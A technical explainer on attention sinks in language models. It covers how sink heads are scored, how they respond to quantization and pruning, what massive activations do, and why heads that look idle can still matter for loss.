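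They tested the scores on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, using MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. For each score, they set a series of thresholds that selected up to about 30% of the heads, replaced the selected heads' outputs with zero, and measured accuracy. They selected heads separately for each input, so a head zeroed on one question could be active on the next. With a good score, many heads can be zeroed before accuracy drops.

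The relative output norm ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 12% of heads on average while staying within 1% of the original accuracy when they used the best alternative score for each model, compared with less than 5% when they used the weight on the first token. This comparison slightly favours the alternatives, because they picked the best of eleven scores for each model on the same benchmark.

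The relative output norm found heads that attention weights missed, partly because the sink is not always the first token. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and OLMo-2 7B splits attention between two sinks. The relative output norm flagged both kinds of head, as well as heads with an ordinary first-token sink.

The attention score also depends heavily on the input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.265 on one benchmark to select 15% of the heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 7B, but only 0.077 on MMLU, where prompts are about 3,000 tokens long. A head that gives 8% of its attention to the first token is not a sink head in any usual sense, so on MMLU the score mostly selected heads that attend elsewhere. The corresponding thresholds for the relative output norm varied much less, from 0.435 to 0.473 across three benchmarks.

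Value and output scores select quite different heads from the first-token score. In Llama 3.1 8B, each score was set to select about 10% of the heads. For every value or output score, fewer than 19% of the heads it selected were also selected by the first-token score, compared with about 10% expected from random selection.

A high sink score still suggests that a head contributes little. When *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time, removing those with high first-token scores consistently had little effect on MMLU accuracy. But a low sink score is poor evidence that a head contributes much.

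Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the output before the projection, because the projection combines the heads' outputs and can make them cancel. Removing a head gives zero on either side of the projection, but the side can affect which heads look small. They repeated the test on three models with lengths taken after the projection:

| Model | Removable heads, measured before projection | Removable heads, measured after projection |
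|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.97% | 9.88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.29% | 5.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.54% | 9.04% |
| Average | 8.60% | 8.29% |

For comparing a head's output with the value it would need, the vector after the output projection is more relevant than the one before it, because later components receive the projected vector. Multiplying by $\lambda$ has the same effect before or after the projection, but the factor that brings the vector closest to its target can differ. For finding inactive heads, neither vector is consistently better.

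### Three definitions of the needed value

The first candidate for the needed value is the head's output in the intact model. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the head's output at a given position in the damaged model, and $\mathbf{h}^*$ its output at the same position in the intact model on the same text. Replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h}^*$ is called activation patching. This requires the intact model, because $\mathbf{h}^*$ is a separate vector for every position of every text. Multiplying $\mathbf{h}$ by a single number can produce $\mathbf{h}^*$ only if the two vectors lie along the same line.

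The second candidate is the multiple of the current output that comes closest to that target. For a factor $\lambda$, the squared error is

$$\|\lambda\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}^*\|^2 = \lambda^2\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h} - 2\lambda\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}^* + \mathbf{h}^*\cdot\mathbf{h}^*$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best factor:

$$\lambda_{\text{near}} = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}^*}{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}} = \frac{\|\mathbf{h}^*\|}{\|\mathbf{h}\|}\cos\theta$$

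where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Zhang and Saab (2025), in *Beacon*, derive the same formula for a problem in quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. They also show that once the factor is optimal, the angle alone determines how good the match can be. The share of the squared error that remains is

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{h}^*\|^2(1-\cos^2\theta)}{\|\mathbf{h}^*-\mathbf{h}\|^2}$$

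If the cosine between the head's output and the value it would need is 1, the best scaling factor removes the whole error. When the cosine is 0, the best factor is zero, which removes the head's output entirely.

The third candidate depends only on the loss. Let $L(\lambda)$ be the model's loss when the head's output is $\lambda$ times its current value at every position. The needed value is then the multiple that minimises $L$. One can search for it by trying many factors, or estimate it from the slope and curvature of $L$ at the current setting:

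$$\lambda_{\text{loss}} - 1 \approx -\frac{L'(1)}{L''(1)}$$

This estimate treats $L$ near 1 as a parabola and takes its lowest point. For example, suppose the loss is 3.5025 at a factor of 0.9, 3.5000 at 1 and 3.4985 at 1.1. The slope is (3.4985 − 3.5025) / 0.2 = −0.02, and the curvature is (3.4985 + 3.5025 − 7.0000) / 0.01 = 0.1. The estimated change is +0.2, which gives a factor of 1.2. The predicted improvement in loss is $L'(1)^2/(2L''(1))$, which is 0.002 here. If the loss gap is 0.50, increasing the head's output by 20% would recover only 0.4% of it.

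The formula works only if the curvature is positive, because otherwise the parabola has no lowest point. It also becomes unreliable when the estimated factor is far from 1, so one should always measure the loss at the proposed factor.

The slope equals the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, summed over positions. One backward pass gives it for every head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used the model's average sensitivity to such a factor to decide which heads to prune. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) explains that their score uses absolute values so that effects with opposite signs don't cancel. For rescaling, the cancellation matters because all texts share one factor. If the slope is −0.3 on half of the texts and +0.3 on the other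 half, the head has an importance score of 0.3 but an average slope of zero. The head affects the loss, but no small change to the shared factor will lower the average loss.

Training can already tune this factor, because scaling the head's output is equivalent to scaling its output projection. In a well-trained intact model, $L'(1)$ should therefore be close to zero on text like the training data. If the slope is clearly nonzero after damage, a different scale would help, but the cause may be damage to other components, which can change how much output from this head is useful.

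*Causal Head Gating* (2025) also chooses scaling factors based on the model's performance. It fits a gate for each head and multiplies the head's output by that gate before the projection. The gates lie between 0 and 1, so the method can identify heads that interfere with a task, but not heads whose output would need to be larger.

### A norm ratio is not a correction factor

The best factor for rescaling a head's output can differ from the ratio of its lengths in the intact and damaged models. For example, let $\mathbf{h} = (2, 0)$ be the output in the damaged model and $\mathbf{h}^* = (3, 4)$ the output in the intact model. Their lengths are 2 and 5, so the norm ratio is 2.5. But $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}^* = 6$ and $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h} = 4$, so the best factor is $6/4 = 1.5$.

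| Factor | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | (2, 0) | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| 1.5 (closest multiple) | (3, 0) | 0 + 16 = 16 |
| 2.5 (matching length) | (5, 0) | 4 + 16 = 20 |

Scaling the head's output by the best factor reduces the squared error from 17 to 16, a drop of only about 6%. Scaling it to the length of the needed value instead raises the error from 17 to 20.

The following identity separates the part of the error that comes from length from the part that comes from angle:

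$$\|\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}^*\|^2 = \big(\|\mathbf{h}\|-\|\mathbf{h}^*\|\big)^2 + 2\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}^*\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

In the example, the length part is 9 and the angle part is 8. Matching the length removes the 9, but the angle part grows from 8 to 20 because the vector now extends further in the wrong direction. When a head's output is too short, length matching increases the error if the cosine is below $(1+\rho)/(2\rho)$, where $\rho = \|\mathbf{h}^*\|/\|\mathbf{h}\|$. In the example, the ratio is 2.5, which gives a limit of 0.7, and the cosine is 0.6. When the output is too long, length matching always reduces the error. Length matching is therefore riskier for heads that appear too weak than for heads that appear too strong.

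*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-32B with a version whose weights were rounded to four bits. It applied the same decomposition to the whole residual stream, after dividing by its squared length. The angle part made up between 88.9% and 98.7% of the squared error, depending on the layer. The vector entering the model's final output layer had turned by 12.5 degrees on average. If a head's output turned by that angle and kept its length, the best rescaling factor would be 0.976 and would remove only 1.2% of the squared error. Individual heads may behave differently from the whole stream, especially if damage mainly shifts how much attention they give to the sink, since this changes the length of their output.

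Rescaling by a norm ratio can work well when the two vectors already point in nearly the same direction. *Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed entire layers from Llama models and multiplied the residual stream by the average ratio between the size of each removed layer's output and the size of its input. Removing 5 of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B by a standard method gave an average perplexity of 28.7 on three datasets. *Prune&Comp* reduced it to 14.6, compared with 8.5 for the intact model. Some of the gain comes from choosing the next layer again after every removal and correction. The layers were selected because their input and output point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine is close to 1 and the norm ratio is close to the best factor. A single damaged head's output may not be so closely aligned with the value it would need.

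Changing the direction of an output takes more than one number. After pruning heads, *SlimLLM* (2025) fits a separate factor and constant to each coordinate of a layer's attention output. In the small example, scaling (2, 0) leaves the second coordinate at 0, but adding a constant of 4 would supply the missing value. With half of LLaMA-7B pruned, the attention and MLP outputs stayed close to their original size, so a single factor shared by all coordinates could correct little.

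The effect of a scaling factor also depends on what it multiplies. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, took the attention output of an ordinary token in Llama 2 7B and amplified only its difference from the average value vector. As they increased the factor, the token became an attention sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not turn the token into a sink.

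Even when calculated correctly, the squared error doesn't predict the recovered fraction, because it weights every direction equally and later layers don't. If later layers use only the first coordinate in the example, a factor of 1.5 fully restores what they use, although it removes just 6% of the squared error, and if they use only the second, no factor helps. The multiple closest to the needed value can therefore be very different from the one that minimises the loss.

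### What averages over tokens hide

The calculations so far concern one position, but a rescaling factor normally applies to all of them. The closest shared factor is

$$\lambda_{\text{near}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^*}{\sum_i \mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_i}$$

This is an average of the best factor at each position, weighted by the squared length of the damaged output, so the positions where the head adds most have the most influence. In an average of lengths, many positions with small outputs can outweigh a few with large ones.

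In the earlier gated head, damage raised the sink's score from 4 to 5, which lowered the gate from 0.064 to 0.024 at silent positions and from 0.953 to 0.881 at active ones. If there are 49 silent positions for each active one, the sink's value vector is zero, and the content vector $c_i$ has length 1 and is unaffected by the damage, then the average output length is 0.0815 in the intact model and 0.0416 in the damaged one, a ratio of 1.96. But the single factor that brings the damaged outputs closest to the intact ones is only 1.14. It reduces the total squared error over the 50 positions from 0.081 to 0.066, while a factor of 1.96 increases it to 0.61, because it nearly doubles the output at the active position, where the head had lost less than 8%. The output directions are correct at every position in this example, so the problem comes entirely from averaging.

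An alternative to averaging a head's output over all tokens is to take the output with the largest norm. *CircuitLens* (2026), which chooses training problems by how strongly certain heads respond to them, does this so that routine tokens don't dilute the result. The resulting score had a correlation of 0.57 with problem length, probably in part because a longer text offers more chances for a large value. *CircuitLens* therefore has to subtract the part of the score that length predicts.

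The first position also needs separate treatment, because the head's output there is exactly the first token's projected value vector, while later outputs mix several vectors. Li and colleagues found that the attention output in an early layer of Llama 2 7B varied much more between random texts at the first position than at later ones. Including the first position in an average can distort the result for short inputs.

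The amount of preceding text also matters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the share of heads with a low relative output norm as three texts grew longer. The share fluctuated at first and then settled. Which heads count as inactive depends on the context, so a comparison between an intact and a damaged model should use the same texts at the same lengths and keep the values for each position.

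### When the reference output is the wrong target

A head in a damaged model receives a damaged residual stream, so its "reference output" can mean either the output it produced in the intact model or the output its intact weights would produce from the damaged stream. If only earlier layers are damaged, the head needs no correction under the second definition but may need a large one under the first.

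Methods for quantizing a model layer by layer face the same choice. Cha, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoreQ* that neither target is reliable in general. Using the damaged stream ignores errors from earlier layers. Using the intact model's output is meant to correct those errors, but the correction can fit accidental features of the small sample of text that the method learns from. Because changing one layer's weights can offset only part of the inherited error, they place the target between the two according to how large that part is. On Llama 3 8B with 3-bit weights, this gave a perplexity of 16.5 on one dataset, compared with 24.7 for the damaged-stream target with the same rounding procedure and 6.1 for the intact model.

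A single rescaling factor is less likely to overfit than a new set of weights, because it is one number estimated from thousands of tokens. But it can correct much less of the inherited error, since it only moves the output along one line.

Restoring a head's intact output can increase the total error if the head's error partly cancels error already in the residual stream. For example, if the stream has an error of +1 along some direction and the head's output adds an error of −0.4 along the same direction, the combined error is 0.6, and restoring the head's intact output raises it to 1. In the quantized Qwen3-32B, Chen, Beyer and colleagues found that the new error in each layer's output tends to oppose the error already in the stream. Over the first 48 of 64 layers, this opposition cancelled about half of the squared error that the layers would otherwise have added. When they removed the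 opposing part of the new errors in layers 17 to 48, the relative error at the end of the model rose by a factor of 2.9. They measured whole layers, so their results do not show how often a single head's error offsets error in the stream.

A better target, then, is often the stream that the head helps to produce. *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (2022) fits one factor $m_h$ for each remaining head in a layer by minimising

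$$\Big\|\Big(x + \sum_h m_h\, o^{(h)}\Big) - \Big(x' + \sum_h o'^{(h)}\Big)\Big\|^2$$

where $x$ and $o^{(h)}$ are the incoming stream and the head outputs in the pruned model, and $x'$ and $o'^{(h)}$ are their counterparts in the original. The best factor for a head now depends on the inherited error and on every other head in the layer. A head can receive a factor other than 1 even if its own output is exactly the same as before the pruning, because a larger or smaller output may compensate for something that is missing elsewhere.

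### Sink heads can change after damage

Comparing "the sink heads" before and after damage assumes that the same heads are sink heads both times. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) tested this assumption for 4-bit quantization in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*. They ran three small models on 500 texts of 4,096 tokens, ranked all the heads in each model by a sink score that excludes the first position, and compared the top 10% before and after quantization.

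| Model | Rank correlation, all heads | Top heads selected | Still selected after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.980 | 34 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.990 | 34 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.983 | 52 | 46 |

Quantization barely changed the overall ranking of heads, but between 12% and 24% of the selected heads dropped off the list. Many heads near the cut-off have similar scores, so a small change can swap them. Much of the overall correlation comes from differences between layers, so it stays high despite larger changes within them. In the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation was only 0.03, so the order of heads after quantization was almost unrelated to the order before.

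The choice of text can matter more than quantization. When Chen, Kuo and Ou left Qwen2.5-1.5B unquantized and switched from web text to long documents with questions, only 18 of the 34 top heads remained among the top heads. Fine-tuning may affect sink heads less. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that it hardly changed the overall distribution of their head scores, although two models with the same distribution can have different top heads.

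Chen, Kuo and Ou did not measure whether these changes affect the model's performance. Their quantized models also used a different number format for calculations, so rounding the weights may not explain the whole shift. The result still matters for measuring damage, because if one selects the top sink heads separately in each model, the difference in their average output combines real changes in the heads with changes in which heads were selected. Selecting the heads in the intact model and measuring the same ones in the damaged model avoids this.

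## What happens when the sink, its causes or the sink heads are removed?

Researchers have removed attention sinks by hiding the sink token from later positions, by disabling whatever turns the first token into a sink, and by deleting the heads that attend to it. Hiding the token or disabling its causes can severely degrade a model's performance, while deleting a single sink head usually changes very little.

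### Hiding the sink token

The best-known result comes from Xiao and colleagues, who found in 2023 that dropping the first four tokens from memory during streaming raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity from 5.40 to 5,158, a loss increase of 6.9. Replacing those tokens with four line breaks gave a perplexity of only 5.60. Llama 2 is old, but the collapse follows from the softmax, which most language models still use.

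The earlier head, with scores of 4 for the sink and 1 and 0 for two other tokens, adds about 6% of its full content. When the sink drops out of memory, the softmax normalises over the remaining tokens, and the other two weights rise from 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.731 and 0.269. The head then adds almost 16 times as much as before, and hundreds of other sink heads do the same at once. The remaining tokens can't easily take over as sinks, because the model computed their stored keys while the old first token was still there. The line breaks worked as sinks because they were at the start of the text.

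Leaving out the start marker from the beginning is a much milder change. The first word of the text then stands in first position, and the model can turn that word into a sink instead. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* tested this on 1,024 educational web texts of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | Sink rate with marker | Sink rate without | Loss with marker | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
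| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

In the Llama models, removing the marker weakened the sink only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the sink rate in Llama 3.1 8B was about 95% with or without it. The loss still rose by 0.13, so a model trained with the marker does benefit from it, but this gap is tiny compared with the 6.9 in the streaming experiment.

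The Mistral result is stranger, because nearly all of its first-token sinks disappeared and the loss fell slightly. The paper suggests that the model came to rely on the marker itself rather than the first position because it was trained with a sliding window, which often excludes the first token, but it does not test this. The sinks may also have moved. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can become sinks too, and the sink rate would miss these because it counts only attention to the first position. The test also used only 64 tokens, and if sinks mainly limit mixing between tokens, losing them should do more harm in longer texts.

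Extra copies of the marker also do harm. With eight markers instead of one, the loss of Llama 3.1 8B on the rest of the text rose from 2.66 to 2.93. Each copy can attend only to itself and to earlier copies. These all have the same value vector, because position in Llama models affects the attention weights but not the values, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The second copy therefore has the same representation as the first, and the model cannot distinguish the real start. Repeating the first word eight times in a text without a marker did less damage, raising the loss from 2.79 to 2.90.

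A model trained without a marker still forms a sink and performs about as well as one trained with it. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* trained models of about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without a marker. The sink rate was 77% with the marker and 80% without it, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, was 59.1% and 59.0%, respectively.

### How a model marks its first token

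If almost any token can become a sink when it is in the first position, the model must have some way to detect that position. Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out how the smallest GPT-2 model does this.

GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector $b_Q$, the query bias, to every query. The attention score for position $j$ then includes the term

$$b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

which depends on $j$ but not on the position that is attending. If this term is large for the first token, every later position has a reason to attend there, whatever its own content.

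GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to each token at the input. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for the first position into a signal in which three coordinates (138, 378 and 447) are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The key matrices in later layers weight these coordinates heavily in the direction of $b_Q$, so the term above becomes very large only for the first token.

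Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account with nine interventions on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each sample to the first token, over layers 4 to 11 of 12.

| Intervention | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
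| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Swap their unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Zero the key weights for the three huge coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The sink hardly depends on the first token's identity, since erasing that identity leaves the sink intact. It depends heavily on the token's position, but only after the MLP has processed the position signal. Swapping the processed signals moved the sink to the second token, while swapping the unprocessed vectors had no effect. This explanation is incomplete, because a good part of the sink remains without the query bias or the three key weights. The experiment also measured only attention, so it doesn't show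 how removing the sink affects the model's loss.

Llama models have no query bias and no position vectors, but they still find the first token. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, they use the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention output is a single unmixed value vector, while every later token gets an average of vectors that partly cancel. The paper models the value vectors as having length 1 and a shared component of length $\alpha$, with the rest pointing in random directions. For attention weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of the output $c$ is

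$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so its output has length 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens gets an output of length 0.57. The real differences are smaller. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, without a start marker, the output length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 within 64 tokens. The MLPs in the first two layers amplify this difference into a long vector that points in almost the same direction for every text.

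This explains why it hardly matters which token comes first. Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and more than 98% developed massive activations there. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models with different components, and even one with attention layers in place of all its MLPs developed sinks in 74% of its heads. Sinks seem to form from whatever components a model has, so disabling one component may remove the sink in one architecture and do nothing in another.

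### Deleting massive activations from a trained model

The vector at the first position is long because of massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues traced these to the MLP in the second of 32 layers. Later layers add values hundreds of times smaller to the same coordinates, so the activations stay almost unchanged until the MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels them by adding their opposite.

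Normalization turns this into a nearly constant signal. Suppose a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates has one coordinate of 3,000 and 4,095 of size 1. RMSNorm scales the large coordinate down to 64 and the others to about 0.02. In an ordinary token whose coordinates all have size 1, RMSNorm would leave them at 1. The first token's own content therefore shrinks by a factor of almost 50 before it reaches any head, and the heads receive nearly the same vector in every text. Sun and colleagues found that the resulting keys vary along only one or two directions, so a head can easily align its queries with them.

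In an early experiment, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) set a few massive activations in Llama 2 models to zero, and performance collapsed. When the paper instead set the same activations to their average over many texts, performance barely changed. The model therefore needs the size of these activations but not any information in them, so they are in effect constants stored in the residual stream.

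In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three largest coordinates at zero or their median, at every position and between all layers. As a control, Li did the same to three random coordinates.

| Model | Attention to first token before | After | Loss before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
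| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Holding random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18, so these three coordinates are special in all three models. In Llama 3 8B, the sink vanished and the attention spread over many tokens instead of moving to a new sink. The heads' attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. The loss of 14.1 is higher than the 11.8 that would come from guessing uniformly among the model's 128,256 tokens.

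GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks, but their loss still rose by 4.5 and 5.8, so the coordinates must do something besides attract attention. Disrupting that other function probably caused some of the collapse in Llama 3 8B too. Li concludes that models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, have no comparably fragile channel. That may be true of their sinks, but it is not true of their loss. The results come from only eight texts per model, but the changes in loss are too large for the small sample to matter much.

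Li's GPT-2 result seems to contradict that of Ran-Milo and colleagues, who weakened the sink by a third when they removed the same three coordinates from the keys. The results may differ because the interventions act at different points. Ran-Milo and colleagues changed the input to the keys after normalization, which left the rest of the first token's vector as small as before. Li removed the coordinates before normalization, which shrinks the divisor and makes everything else in the first token's vector many times larger. That may be enough to make the token stand out in another way.

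The effect of scaling a single coordinate after normalization fits this reading. Raising only coordinate 447 at the first position increases the attention that nearly every head in GPT-2's later layers gives to the first token, and lowering it decreases that attention. This happens because the queries in these layers tend to point in the direction that the coordinate adds to the key, as earlier work discussed by Ran-Milo and colleagues found. However, neither research group tested the explanation of the conflict directly, and the two groups used texts of different lengths.

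### Training a model that doesn't need them

A trained model may depend on a feature that it would not have needed if it had been trained without it. To test this, Sun and colleagues changed the design of their 7-billion-parameter model before training, then trained each version on 100 billion tokens. For the last row of the table, they kept the standard design but computed the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024.

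| Version | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalization after each attention or MLP block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately, no normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| One gate per head, based on the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss only at later positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

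Sinks can form without massive activations, and most sinks can disappear even as massive activations grow tenfold. Perplexity hardly changes in any version. Deleting the same features from a trained model is disastrous only because the rest of the model has adapted to them.

Why, then, do standard models develop massive activations at all? Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the answer in training. A model learns from gradients, which show how the loss would respond to small changes and which flow backwards along the same paths that information takes forwards. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output at position $t$, before the projection, the gradient at the first token's value vector is

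$$\nabla_{v_1} L = \sum_{t} a_{t1}\, g_t$$

A sink therefore collects gradients from the whole text. If 2,000 positions each give it 90% of their attention, its weights in this sum total 1,800, while those of every other token total about 0.1 on average. Many of the gradients cancel, but in the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token was still typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

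Massive activations reduce this pressure. RMSNorm's backward pass divides the gradient by roughly the size of the input vector, so a first token with a residual stream a hundred times larger passes about a hundredth of the gradient back to earlier layers. Chen and colleagues argue that training enlarges the first token's vector for this reason.

They tested the idea by giving the model another way to shrink the gradient. Their method, V-scale, replaces each value vector $v$ with

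$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\; v$$

where $C$ is a learned number for each head. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged, but short ones shrink, and so do the gradients that flow back through them. If $\|v\|^2$ is nine times $C$, 90% of the gradient gets through in most directions. If it is a ninth of $C$, only 10% gets through in most directions and 28% along $v$ itself. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so V-scale mostly weakens the gradients at the sink. It doesn't touch the queries and keys, and the heads remain free to attend to the first token.

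The result matched the prediction. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the ratio of the first token's gradient to the average fell from about 40 to 5.6. The massive activations became much smaller, while the sinks remained and grew slightly stronger in several layers. A billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

V-scale also shortens the sink's value vector in the forward pass, which alone could have caused the change. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another small model, shrinking only the gradients and leaving the value vectors unchanged. Its massive activations also became smaller, and most of its sinks survived. This control makes the gradient explanation fairly convincing for small Llama-style models, though it does not rule out other influences.

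The V-scale model did about as well as the standard one on ordinary benchmarks. It was better at finding one of several facts hidden in a long text, with 71.6% correct at 2,048 tokens compared with the standard model's 65.0%, but results were mixed on harder tests with a single hidden fact. Its smaller activations also made compression easier. With 8-bit numbers and a fixed range, the standard model's retrieval fell almost to zero at 2,048 tokens, while the V-scale model kept much of its retrieval ability.

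*What Makes Position Zero Special?* argues that models benefit from forming sinks early. Its method reserves a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first token and the rest for all other tokens, which makes the first token easy to recognise. In billion-parameter models trained at the lowest of three learning rates, this raised the sink rate from 54% to 71% and the average accuracy on five benchmarks from 52.3% to 54.6%. But a model with gated attention reached the same 54.6% with sinks in only 0.5% of its heads, and a third variant scored 53.9% with slightly fewer sinks than the standard model. An easily recognised first token may help a model that relies on sinks, but a high sink rate doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself.

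### Deleting sink heads

The massive activations in Llama 2 7B last from the second layer to the second-to-last. All 928 heads in the layers between read the first token's vector, so changing the two or three coordinates that hold its massive activations affects nine tenths of the model's heads. Deleting one sink head, however, removes only what that head adds to the residual stream. The first token keeps its massive activations, and every other head can still use it as a sink.

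In the single-head tests from *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, deleting a head with a high sink score barely changed MMLU accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B or Gemma-3-4B. Deleting a head with a low score had more varied effects and occasionally caused a clear drop in accuracy. These drops were largest in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads, while the other two models each have more than 1,000.

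Many heads can be removed at once if they are chosen well. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed 12% of heads, which would be more than 120 in a model with 1,024, while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1%. Choosing heads by their relative output norm preserved accuracy better than choosing them at random, so not just any 12% of heads would do. But they selected the heads afresh for every input, so the 12% is not a fixed set that could be deleted permanently.

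*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* deleted a fixed set of heads. It ranked heads by their sink score on MMLU questions, excluded the first and last layers, and permanently set the output projections of the top-ranked heads to zero, without retraining or rescaling afterwards. The table gives accuracy averaged over eight benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text. The loss gap is the natural log of the ratio between the two perplexities.

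| Model | Pruned | Accuracy before | After | Perplexity before | After | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 10.2 | 11.3 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 17.3 | 19.9 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 10.2 | 13.6 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 7.7 | 20.6 | 0.98 |

Pruning by sink scores preserved average accuracy better than two other pruning methods in all four models. Mag-SP removes the parts with the smallest weights, while Wanda-SP also considers the size of the activations that each weight multiplies. These results don't include a comparison with random selection.

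### Why "removable" does not mean "useless"

The loss gap of 0.98 shows that a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B matters, even though accuracy alone would suggest it does very little. The gap means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next words fell to 38% of what it was.

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show this because it depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 before pruning and 0.4 afterwards, with 0.2 for each of the other three answers. It still answers correctly, but its loss on that question has risen by 0.56. MMLU accuracy also depends only on the prediction at the last position of each prompt, so it doesn't measure whether a head helps predict the earlier words.

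Perplexity and accuracy can rank pruning methods in opposite order. On Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda-SP raised perplexity less than pruning by sink score did, to 10.8 (a loss gap of 0.33), but its average accuracy was lower, at 57.2% compared with 63.1%. Accuracy is therefore not a reliable way to decide which heads matter for recovering a loss gap.

The average also hides differences between benchmarks. In the pruned Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell by about one percentage point, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the model lost about a third of its above-chance accuracy. Yet the paper had chosen these heads by their sink scores on MMLU questions, and removing single heads with high scores had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy.

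Small effects can add up to such a drop. If the 25% refers to heads, the paper removed 256 of them, and splitting the loss gap evenly would give less than 0.004 per head. An effect that small would be undetectable in an accuracy score, since MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The heads may also matter more together than separately, which single-head tests can't detect either.

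Another problem is that a head may be idle only on the texts used for the test. For example, when a word or phrase appears a second time, induction heads attend to what followed it the first time, which helps the model continue the pattern. Li found that on ordinary text, three such heads in GPT-2 gave between 79% and 97% of their attention to the first token, so they would be among the first heads removed if heads were ranked by sink score. Li then gave the model a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction heads kept their attention on the first token during the original sequence, but during the copy they put 84% to 93% of it on the token to be copied.

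The switching between computer code and Wikipedia text that Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B also shows up in the loss. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text did not change the loss on that text, so a researcher who tested only on Wikipedia would have called the head useless.

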